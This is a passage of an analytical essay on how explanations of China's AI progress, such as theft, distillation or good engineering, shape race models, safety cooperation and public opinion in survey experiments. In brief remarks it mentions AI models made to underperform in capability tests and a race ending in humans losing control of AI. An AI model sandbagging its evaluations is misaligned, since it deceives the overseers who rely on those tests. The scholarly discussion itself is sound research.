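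So a belief in theft may be a reason to favour an agreement, though people don't usually use it that way. The argument fails if thieves can take model weights, because a pause gives them months to steal the leader's best model. It holds better for distillation, which a company can limit by controlling who uses its models.

Joint safety work can itself leak knowledge to a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a leader may refuse to cooperate for fear that the work will improve the rival's models more than its own. Someone who blames theft for the rival's progress has the most reason to fear this. But the risk depends on what the two sides share, and Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verifying agreements and work on shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation. They cite the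 early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

### When knowing a rival's ability raises the danger

Other formal models of AI races leave out copying but show how beliefs about a rival's ability affect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e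 measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat and expect s(1 − e), or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win, and expect about s − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good when s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and enmity e of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 50 per cent.

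Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to gamble. A leader that blames theft for its rival's progress may feel further ahead, which in this model would let it be more careful. But if it then punishes the follower until the follower dreads an American victory, it may lose all the safety it gained.

A leader that wrongly dismisses its rival as a copier can lose the race. Suppose it believes its lead is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, and so chooses safety of 0.5. A follower that knows the true lead cuts its own safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then about 70 per cent, much the same as before, but the leader's rival has the AI.

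Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that more information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities of up to 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close. At low enmity, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

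In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. State i beats state j with probability exp(mkᵢ)/(exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)), where kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 88 per cent when m is 10. States cut fewer corners on safety when doing so barely raises their chance of winning. Open information is then riskier than private information only in very decisive races, because learning that a rival is far away calms the race and learning that it is close intensifies it.

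Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to show that a false belief about a rival's speed can be enough to set off a great deal of effort. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 Washington learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as something a state simply has, like its wealth, and leave spying to future work, so their model cannot show how a state would respond if it believed its rival was catching up through theft.

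Safety warnings can also indicate how fast a laboratory is moving. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Ding models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI and can warn others about it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor how advanced the laboratory is, and the competitor may speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they have more to lose. An incident hotline between Washington and Beijing could have the same problem, particularly if each side is trying to work out how fast the other is moving.

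### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The usual argument for staying ahead is that a leader with time to spare can pause to make its systems safe. Anthropic made a version of this argument in May 2026 in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The company blamed distillation and the evasion of export controls for Chinese developers being close behind, and wrote that acting on both might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It added that such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

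For this to work, denial has to produce the lead, and the leader has to use it for safety. Whether denial can produce a lead depends on why the rival is catching up. If Chinese companies are catching up mainly by distilling the leader's models, closing off access to those models should widen the gap considerably. If they rely mainly on their own engineers, closing off access does little, and chip controls help only to the extent that those engineers need the chips. If state money drives their progress, Beijing can replace some of what denial takes away.

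Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that the gap shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. This is a good reason not to promise a two-year lead, but it does not show that the controls had no effect. The gap might have closed faster without them, and it is longer on private tests. We would also expect the gap to narrow if copying had become easier, so people who credit theft and people who credit efficiency can both cite the narrowing as evidence.

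A leader also might not use its lead for safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits grow with their own AI's capability, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable AI gets ahead of safety research. When that danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. So a lead does not produce caution by itself, and a leader that thinks the danger is small will keep racing. Holding back is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

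How the leader spends the time matters too. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, and 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research. But capping the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe to 97 per cent, because the cap slows the leader mostly near the end, and the follower draws level when the systems are most dangerous. All these figures assume that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, and that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes. A self-reliant follower would overtake the leader well before a 12-month pause ended.

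The lead may even make the follower more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when two countries are highly hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the follower is not very capable, or the hostility is moderate, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A long American lead therefore looks safest if the theft explanation is true and China could not do much alone, and most dangerous if China's engineers are nearly as good as America's and the two governments are highly hostile.

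But a rival that relies on theft is also the one most likely to steal the research that gives the leader its lead. Barnett and Scher think that companies guard their research secrets poorly, and that the United States would struggle even to measure its lead, partly because developers could make their models underperform in tests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing for a lead could provoke a war or end in humans losing control of the AI. The leader would need time to guard against losing control, and racing uses up that time. The lead argument is strongest when the rival depends on copying and the leader has good security and a firm plan to stop, but American companies meet at best some of these conditions.

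### What players do with a lead

People in an AI race experiment behaved somewhat as the lead argument predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

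The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. The clearest other pattern among the 338 players was that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more, and players who were ahead less, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They had not planned the tests for these two patterns in advance, so the results need repeating. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike in a race where one side's accident harms both.

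Richer games include theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies in the United States and China. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves across all the games. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so long leads were not typical. The company players tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it in private.

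The players found cooperation hard, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Good outcomes still almost always required rivals to coordinate. This evidence comes from the recollections of the three people who ran most of the sessions, who did not compare games with theft to games without it. But it suggests that a leader should not count on having an undisturbed year to work on safety. The facilitators became more worried about a race leading to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

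## Experiments on how Americans and Chinese read each other

When a Chinese company closes the gap in AI, Americans already have an opinion of what China wants, and the Chinese have an opinion of America. Political scientists have measured these opinions in experiments, though mostly with scenarios about warships, tariffs and nuclear weapons. The experiments show how much suspicion people hold before anyone explains the rival's rise, and how hard that suspicion is to reduce. None of them varies the reason for the rise, so they can't show whether people who blame theft become more hostile than people who credit good engineers.

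### Each side sees itself as the defender

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports 2016 surveys of the American and Chinese public about military confrontations set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Both groups attributed their own side's actions to defence and the other side's to aggression, which is the mistake that drives conflict in the spiral model. The Chinese respondents did so more strongly. They also thought much worse of American intentions than Americans thought of Chinese intentions, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph.

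Many scholars have hoped that empathy would break this pattern, so the researchers asked some respondents to first consider the other side's point of view. This made Americans more willing to de-escalate when China did, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate when the United States de-escalated, which they saw as weakness. They seem to have imagined the American point of view as the hostile one they already expected, which gave them more reason to be firm.

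Abbe cites other experiments in which imagining a competitor's view did harm. In one, students in the Chinese province of Zhejiang played a game in which they could send money to a partner. After considering the partner's point of view, they sent more if the game was cooperative and less if it was competitive. In another, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie. Taking the other side's perspective apparently reinforces the existing relationship, whether cooperative or competitive.

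Two other papers are more hopeful about empathy. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports, from a three-wave survey, that considering an issue from other countries' perspectives raises Americans' support for international agreements, though party loyalty weakens the effect. Those agreements need not involve a rival. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of American and Chinese data on the South China Sea, concludes that perspective-taking reduces the wish to escalate, and that nationalism predicts hawkish views much more consistently. However, the effects ran in opposite directions in the two countries, which is hard to reconcile with a single conclusion for both. It would be unwise to apply either paper's result to a dispute over AI.

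Perceived similarity may matter more than effort. Abbe describes a study in which Daniel Ames and colleagues found that most of the American adults who took part wanted less military activity in the South China Sea and assumed that Chinese citizens wanted more. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their own preferences, while those who felt different fell back on a stereotype of a competitive people who want to dominate. This suggests that an explanation of a rival's success could matter by changing how similar the rival seems, though Ames and colleagues did not test that. For example, an American who reads about clever, underpaid engineers in Beijing may find them familiar, while one who reads about thieves may not.

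Psychologists have often found that Americans explain behaviour by a person's character, whereas East Asians give more weight to circumstances. If Chinese respondents have that habit, it did not lead them to see American naval patrols as defensive.

The 2016 data are also old. Abbe thinks Americans may now react more as the Chinese did, because their opinion of China fell sharply afterwards. The share of Americans with a favourable view rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, but most still have an unfavourable view, so Americans' more conciliatory response in 2016 is a poor guide to how they would respond today.

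### Trying to reassure people

If people could be reminded of good reasons to be less afraid, a government might calm a race without changing its policies. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried this in parallel experiments in the United States and China, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma:

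- People can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so a country can arm itself without alarming its neighbours.
- Trade gives both countries something to lose.
- Nuclear weapons make a great power very hard to conquer, so it has less to fear from a rival's other forces.
- The other side is frightened too.

None of the four reduced the sense of threat much. Bell and Quek conclude that the security dilemma is relatively hard to resolve, at least between the United States and China.

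A reminder in a survey is a weak treatment, though. Telling people that some weapons are purely defensive is different from a government scrapping its offensive ones, so the experiments are better evidence against public relations than against arms control. Experiments on AI could face the same problem. If a paragraph about nuclear weapons barely changes people's fear of China, a paragraph about distillation may not change it either, and finding no effect would not prove that explanations are unimportant in real life.

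Money and video had more effect in *War or Peace?* (2017), by a team from universities in the United States, China and Japan. Pairs of players sat at separate computers, each with a red button. If neither pressed it within 30 seconds, each American player received $14. Otherwise, whoever pressed first received $12 and the other got nothing.

Both players do best if nobody presses, but fear of being attacked can justify pressing. Suppose a player thinks the other will press with probability q, and that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. Waiting then earns 14(1 − q) dollars on average, and pressing earns 12(1 − q) + 6q. Even a player with no wish to hurt anyone should therefore press if q seems to be above one quarter.

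Among 320 students, the Chinese and Japanese pressed the button more often against each other and against Americans than against people from their own country. Players who saw relations between two countries as more competitive also pressed it more often. The researchers then let players who had pressed the button switch to another one, which cost both players 2 dollars and ruined neither. Switching showed that a player had wanted protection, and the results indicated that most attacks were defensive.

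The researchers next showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews with experts on US-China economic ties. People who watched a more positive account attacked Chinese players less, while those who watched a more negative one became angrier about China's rise and attacked more. The positive video did not reduce attacks on Japanese players, so it had not simply put people in a good mood.

This looks inconsistent with Bell and Quek, who found that reminders about economic ties did little. The sample of 127 is small, and Americans in 2017 may have been easier to reassure than they were after the pandemic. The treatments also differed, and an expert on television is probably more persuasive than a sentence in a questionnaire. Still, *War or Peace?* comes closer than the other experiments here to showing that a story about China can change how Americans treat Chinese people, even with their own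 money at stake. That story was about whether the two economies help each other, not how China had grown rich.

### Haste and strength

People also favour firmness when they have little time. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people lean towards retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and towards diplomacy when they think carefully. They support this with an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large text analysis of what American officials wrote during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They explain that the instinct survived because standing firm solved problems for our ancestors. The four studies are better evidence for the link between haste and firmness than for this evolutionary explanation.

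People have to form opinions quickly after a sudden release like Kimi K3. If the argument is right, their first reactions should favour denial and punishment, whatever caused the rival's progress. Some may then settle on theft as the explanation because it justifies a response they already want.

Caleb Pomeroy, one of the three, has studied a related effect. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy 2025) argues that a sense of power makes people trust their intuition and so see more threats, whereas most theorists assume that stronger countries feel safer.

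In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was six months from having a nuclear bomb. All read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much stronger and that an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme. The rest read that the two countries were about equally strong and that an attack would have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it. Respondents who read that their country was stronger rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among those who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

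A longer version in May 2024, with 1,434 US adults, added a group whose country was much weaker and had only a 5 per cent chance of success. The table shows how much higher the strong group scored than the weak group.

| Statement or question | Scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.24 |
| Other nearby countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7 points | 0.15 |
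| The situation is urgent | 7 points | 0.37 |
| How confident are you in your assessment of the threat? | 10 points | 0.45 |
| Do you support attacking the nuclear sites? | 10 points | 1.21 |

The largest difference is the least surprising, because attacking makes more sense when it will probably work. The same reasoning explains the difference in how urgent it seemed to act. It is more surprising that strong players thought worse of the neighbour's intentions, although it had behaved identically. That effect is small, and earlier experiments had conflicting results. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that people in the stronger position saw less military threat, and Dustin Tingley got mixed results when power was rising or falling.

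Pomeroy also has evidence about real countries. Americans who had to answer quickly about a future crisis over Taiwan saw China as more threatening and more aggressive than those who had time. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger saw more danger from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. This is only a correlation, and a government that boasts of its strength while warning of enemies could produce both beliefs. The pattern did hold after controlling for membership of the ruling party.

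In the race models, a leader who dismisses its rival as a copier may feel far enough ahead to be more careful. If Pomeroy is right, feeling far ahead may also make China seem more menacing, which would undo some of the extra caution. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Being overtaken

The fact that a rival is catching up may matter more than the explanation for it. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) tested whether that fact alone makes people less willing to cooperate. Between November 2020 and February 2021, it surveyed 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese about a proposed trade agreement. In each country, one group saw a graph forecasting that their own economy would pull further ahead of an unnamed partner's, a second saw one forecasting that the partner would overtake them by 2030, and a third saw a forecast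 of China overtaking the United States, with both countries named. A control group saw no forecast. Everyone then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

Americans in the control group gave an average score of 0.7. The average was 0.4 among those told their country was about to lose its lead to an unnamed partner, and 0.1 when the partner was China. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as falls of 43 and 86 per cent, but these percentages are misleadingly large because zero is only the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would average 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1, which are falls of 8 and 16 per cent from the control group. A drop of 0.6 points is still large for an effect produced by a few sentences and a graph. Most Americans in the last group no longer leaned clearly towards an agreement.

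American support fell twice as much when China was overtaking the United States as when an unnamed country was. The extra fall could be due to dislike of China, because no American saw a forecast in which China was named and the United States kept its lead. The Chinese results suggest that naming the country matters a lot. Chinese support fell by 18 per cent when an unnamed partner was overtaking China, and by 28 per cent when China was overtaking the United States, even though that forecast favoured China. A forecast of pulling ahead of an unnamed partner made little difference in either country, perhaps because people already expected it.

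The researchers also asked respondents how they expected their country to fare in the international order over the next ten years. These expectations accounted for 97 per cent of the gap in American support between the rising and declining forecasts, and for 63 per cent in China. These shares are less certain than the fall in support because the researchers randomly assigned the graphs but not the expectations, and pessimists might also dislike trade for other reasons. Support fell more in parts of America that had faced more Chinese imports, but it fell elsewhere too. *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), the published version of the study, reaches the same main conclusion.

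So a rival's progress can reduce support for cooperation when people aren't told what caused it. Participants could presumably supply their own reasons. An American who saw China's line cross America's may have thought of stolen technology, cheap labour or hard work. The 0.6-point drop is then an average over the explanations Americans already believed, and giving them one explanation might make the drop larger or smaller.

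Trade is also an imperfect stand-in for safety cooperation. A trade agreement could help China overtake the United States faster, which gives worried Americans a reason to oppose it. A hotline gives them no such reason, and joint testing does so only if it leaks knowledge to China.

In a separate survey, Pomeroy found that Americans who read that their country's power had grown saw more security threats than those who read that it had shrunk. This need not conflict with the results on decline, because the two studies measured different things. A person can feel threatened without wanting less trade, and can oppose a trade deal because it seems a bad bargain. The United States still leads in AI but is losing ground, so both effects could be at work, and neither favours cooperation.

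### How the Chinese respond to being shut out

When a leader tries to slow a rival down, the rival's reaction affects what denial achieves. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three experiments in China during the trade war with the United States, each with about 3,000 people. They asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some respondents first read that the United States had raised its own barriers.

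| Survey | Average without the reminder | Change after the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | from 13% to 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | from 53% to 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | from 52% to 70% |

The reminder had much the same effect under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and whether or not China had been singled out. In the second survey, people who read that Washington had targeted China averaged 3.50, and those who read that it had targeted all its major partners averaged 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

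Real events seem to have changed opinion much more than the reminders did. Between the first two surveys, Washington raised tariffs on 200 billion dollars of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 per cent and effectively barred American firms from dealing with Huawei. Support for open trade fell by about two points among people who saw no reminder. The two surveys sampled different people, so something else could have contributed, but the fall remained after adjusting for age, income, education and news habits.

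Two of the surveys also included an experiment on advanced technology, the closest of all this work to AI. People who read about American restrictions on high-tech products became much less willing to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms in general, not just American ones. Steinberg and Tan found the same with trade, where a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support. In an Argentine survey of 1,216 people in December 2019, shortly after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium, a similar reminder also reduced support for open trade.

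Chinese leaders have reasoned similarly. In 2018 Xi Jinping said that rising protectionism was forcing China to rely on itself. If a leading country cuts off access because its rival is copying, it may push the rival to develop its own chips and methods, which would make the theft explanation less true over time. Fewer people in the rival country might then want to work with foreigners, possibly including on safety, though no one in these experiments answered a question about safety.

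Reading about a shared rule softened the reaction somewhat. In the second survey, some people who read about American tariffs also read that raising China's own tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of people who read only about the tariffs, which made up a little over half of the drop caused by reading about them. The two countries have no comparable binding rules on AI.

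The texts gave no reason for the American measures, so the experiments don't show how Chinese readers would react if they learned that Washington was punishing a proven theft. They might accept the punishment as fair, or they might take the accusation as a further insult. The respondents were internet users, younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen, but the effects were similar across age, income and education within the sample, with one exception among older people.

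### Would officials react differently?

Almost all these respondents were ordinary members of the public, but officials and company executives decide on chip controls and hotlines. Political scientists have often doubted that the public can stand in for such decision-makers. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer collected 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, along with 12 waves of foreign policy surveys over 43 years. He found that scholars had overstated how differently elites decide. Many of the gaps in attitudes came from elites' personal characteristics and had little to do with expertise in foreign affairs.

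This is a good reason to expect officials to share the public's suspicion and support for retaliation. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, and it is not direct evidence about explanations of a rival's success in AI. Officials also know more than survey respondents. An official who has had an intelligence briefing on how Moonshot trained its models may have a firm view of the cause that a short text would not change.

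Officials also decide in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, and more diverse groups did no better. One of these biases is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because their opponent made it. Officials in Washington could undervalue a Chinese proposal for common testing, for example, even if they supported an identical American one.

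Groups may also be slower than individuals to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. If the same is true of judgements about theft, a committee that settles on an explanation in the first week may keep it after the evidence no longer supports it.

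A president's advisers also matter. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. A change of advisers could therefore change AI policy while explanations of China's progress stayed the same.

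American specialists on China disagree more than their public debate suggests. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a noticeable range of views, but many participants spoke of "hawkflation" or "groupthink" in Washington. People who feel pressure to sound hawkish may take a harder line in public than they do in private. For example, an official who publicly attributes China's progress to theft may privately put more weight on Chinese engineering, and anyone inferring beliefs from speeches will probably miss the difference.

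## Experiments that change the stated cause of a loss or a gain

The experiments on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other never varied the reason for the rival's rise. Economists and political scientists who study trade have come closer by telling all participants about the same loss or gain, varying the stated cause, and asking what the government should do. Nearly all of this work is about jobs and tariffs, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

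### One factory closure, six causes

In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik showed more than 5,000 Americans a newspaper-style article about a clothing factory (*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, 2020). In six versions the factory was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and a company spokesman attributed the closure to new technology, weak demand, mistakes by managers, or a move of production to France or to Cambodia. The sixth version repeated the Cambodian one and added a sentence about unsafe conditions and child labour in developing countries. A control group read only about the factory's plans for the year.

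Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, help the workers who lost their jobs with money or training, or restrict clothing imports. Each group had about 800 people. The percentages below adjust for differences in their backgrounds and politics.

| Stated cause | Chose import limits | Support for helping workers, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No layoffs (control) | 9% | |
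| Bad management | 10% | Higher |
| New technology | 14% | No clear change |
| Weak demand | 15% | No clear change |
| Move to France | 23% | Lower |
| Move to Cambodia | 29% | Lower |
| Move to Cambodia, with labour abuses | 29% | Lower |

The workers were in the same trouble in all six stories, but the cause changed both how much people wanted the government to do and what they wanted it to do, so they were not responding only to the harm. When production moved abroad, import limits gained support partly at the expense of help for the workers. In the Cambodian version, the share choosing "do nothing" fell by 13 points and the share choosing import limits rose by 20, so the share choosing help for workers must have fallen by about 7.

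People did not match the remedy to the cause very carefully, though. Support for import limits rose by 5 or 6 points when the stated cause was automation or a change in fashion, which import limits do not address. Similarly, some people might support chip controls after any bad news about the American lead, even if it has nothing to do with chips.

Bad management was the only cause that left support for import limits roughly unchanged. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people were unwilling to reward managers for their own mistakes, since a tariff helps a factory's owners as well as its workers. The usual argument about a narrowing AI gap leaves out a similar explanation, that American companies wasted their lead. Someone who believed that might not want the US government to shield those companies from Chinese competitors, however the competitors had caught up.

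The sentence about labour abuses is the closest the experiment comes to an accusation of cheating, and it added nothing to overall demand for import limits. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that naming Cambodia may already have led readers to assume its factories treat workers badly, that readers may not have cared, or that opposing reactions may have cancelled out. The sentence seemed to make Hillary Clinton's supporters 2 to 3 points more protectionist and Donald Trump's 4 to 6 points less so, though these differences could be due to chance.

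If the first reason is right, a paragraph about distillation might not change the answers of Americans who already assume that Chinese companies copy, because the theft explanation would already be affecting their answers, even in the control group.

Party made more difference than any other characteristic. Stories about moving production abroad raised support for import limits by 33 points among Trump's supporters and by 9 among Clinton's. Even so, one short article was enough to make Clinton's supporters as protectionist as Trump's supporters who had not read about layoffs.

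### American robots and foreign robots

The factory stories vary the type of cause and whether it is foreign at the same time, because the foreign causes involve workers in another country and the domestic ones mostly don't. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) separates the two. The experiment used an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan, caused by either automation or the relocation of jobs. The jobs moved either overseas or to another US state, and the technology that replaced workers came from either American firms or firms in Europe and Asia. The foreign-technology version included a photograph of the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese company.

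They expected the answers to depend on economic nationalism, their term for the wish for one's country to make things for itself. In their model, a change such as cheaper imports raises total income by A. The winners gain αA, where α is greater than 1, and the losers lose (α − 1)A. With A at 10 and α at 1.25, the winners gain 12.5 and the losers lose 2.5. A government can block the change, for instance with a tariff, or let it happen and pay the losers out of the winners' gains. Economic nationalists like blocking imports for its own sake but dislike holding back an industry in which their country leads, so they should favour tariffs in response to offshoring and payments to workers in response to American robots.

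In the autumn of 2020, Chaudoin and Mangini tested how the stated cause of job losses affects support for government action. They asked 3,154 Americans to rate three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting automation. They then calculated each policy's share of a person's total rating. When the stated cause was foreign robots instead of American ones, the share for limits on automation was 2.3 percentage points higher and the share for unemployment benefits was 2.1 points lower. When the jobs had moved overseas, the share for benefits was 3.1 points lower than with American robots. Only moving jobs overseas clearly raised total demand for government action.

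These shifts are small, but the first is the closest this work comes to a foreign rival with good technology. The machines did the same job, and people wanted to restrict them more when foreigners had built them. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that as China and others catch up in automation, American nationalists may come to want limits on the technology in general, including American machines. In AI, the efficiency explanation would then lead some people towards restriction rather than harder work at home.

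In the model, blocking a change and compensating for it are also partial substitutes, because a government that blocks more has fewer losers to compensate. Denying a rival technology and increasing one's own effort could be substitutes too. Americans who think chip controls will hold China back may see less need to pay for research. If so, the theft explanation could raise support for denial and lower support for own effort, but participants in this experiment did not choose between the two.

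### Deserved and undeserved success

Research on envy gives a reason to expect different explanations for a rival's gains to lead to different kinds of escalation. *Leveling up and down* (2009) distinguishes benign envy, which makes people want to improve their own position, from malicious envy, which makes them want to damage the better-off person's position. Dutch has a separate word for each. The same researchers later studied what determines which kind a person feels.

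In one experiment, 124 people imagined working in a call centre where a colleague had just received a raise and they had not. In some versions the colleague had brought in more clients than they had, and in others fewer. Participants then rated, from 0 to 8, how much they would feel inspired and work harder, and how much they would gossip about the colleague and secretly hope the colleague lost clients.

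| | Colleague deserved the raise | Colleague did not deserve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspired, would work harder | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Would gossip and hope for the colleague's failure | 2.5 | 4.0 |

People said they would be about equally jealous in every version, so deservingness changed what they wanted to do about their jealousy, not how strong it was. The chance of catching up also mattered, but only when the raise was deserved. In that case, people who could try again in three months were more inspired than those who had to wait a year. Lange (2015) proposes a similar model, in which deservingness and a person's control over reaching the other's level both shape the kind of envy that results.

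Applied to AI, this implies that the theft explanation should lead to denial and the efficiency explanation to own effort. An American who thinks Moonshot reached the frontier by copying should want to cut off its access to American technology, while one who thinks it has excellent engineers should want better universities, more research money and more data centres at home. The second reaction should also depend on believing that the effort will succeed, so someone who admires Chinese engineers but thinks America can no longer keep pace with them has little reason to choose own effort.

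The subsidy explanation is harder to classify. When people recalled real episodes, they felt resentment if the other person's own conduct had caused the unfair advantage, and malicious envy if circumstances had. By that reasoning, a thief should provoke resentment. A subsidised company is more like the colleague with the undeserved raise, because someone else chose to favour it. Either feeling could lead to denial, but people who resent a thief probably also want punishment.

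The prediction may not carry over neatly to the AI race. Most of the participants were about 20 years old, and they imagined a wage dispute with someone they knew. Envy is a reaction to someone who is better off, while the United States is ahead in AI and worried about losing its lead. People whose rival is catching up may feel more threatened than envious, and a threat can justify denial even if the rival has earned all of its progress.

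### Falling behind and fairness

The most direct challenge is evidence that Americans think it unfair to come off worse than another country, even when the other country has worked harder. Brutger and Rathbun ran two survey experiments in late 2017, each with a little over 3,000 Americans, and reported them in *Fair Play?*, the working version of *Fair Share?* (2021). In the first, the United States and a trading partner each agreed to cut tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 per cent.

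People judged equal cuts the fairest, including equal cuts of 30 per cent, so they did not judge fairness only by what helped America most. But they minded an unequal deal much less when the partner made the bigger cut. Half supported equal deals and about the same share supported deals that favoured the United States, while support for deals that favoured the partner was 20 points lower. Brutger and Rathbun call this sense of fairness "myopic" because people see injustice to themselves more clearly than injustice to others.

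The second experiment is more relevant to the efficiency explanation. It described an existing agreement that had left trade balanced, led the United States to export twice as much as it imported, or led it to import twice as much as it exported. It also stated which country's workers were more productive, and participants took "productive" to mean hard-working. If people thought harder workers deserved to do better, they should have accepted an American deficit with a country whose workers were twice as productive. Instead, they judged a deficit about equally unfair whatever the productivity of either side.

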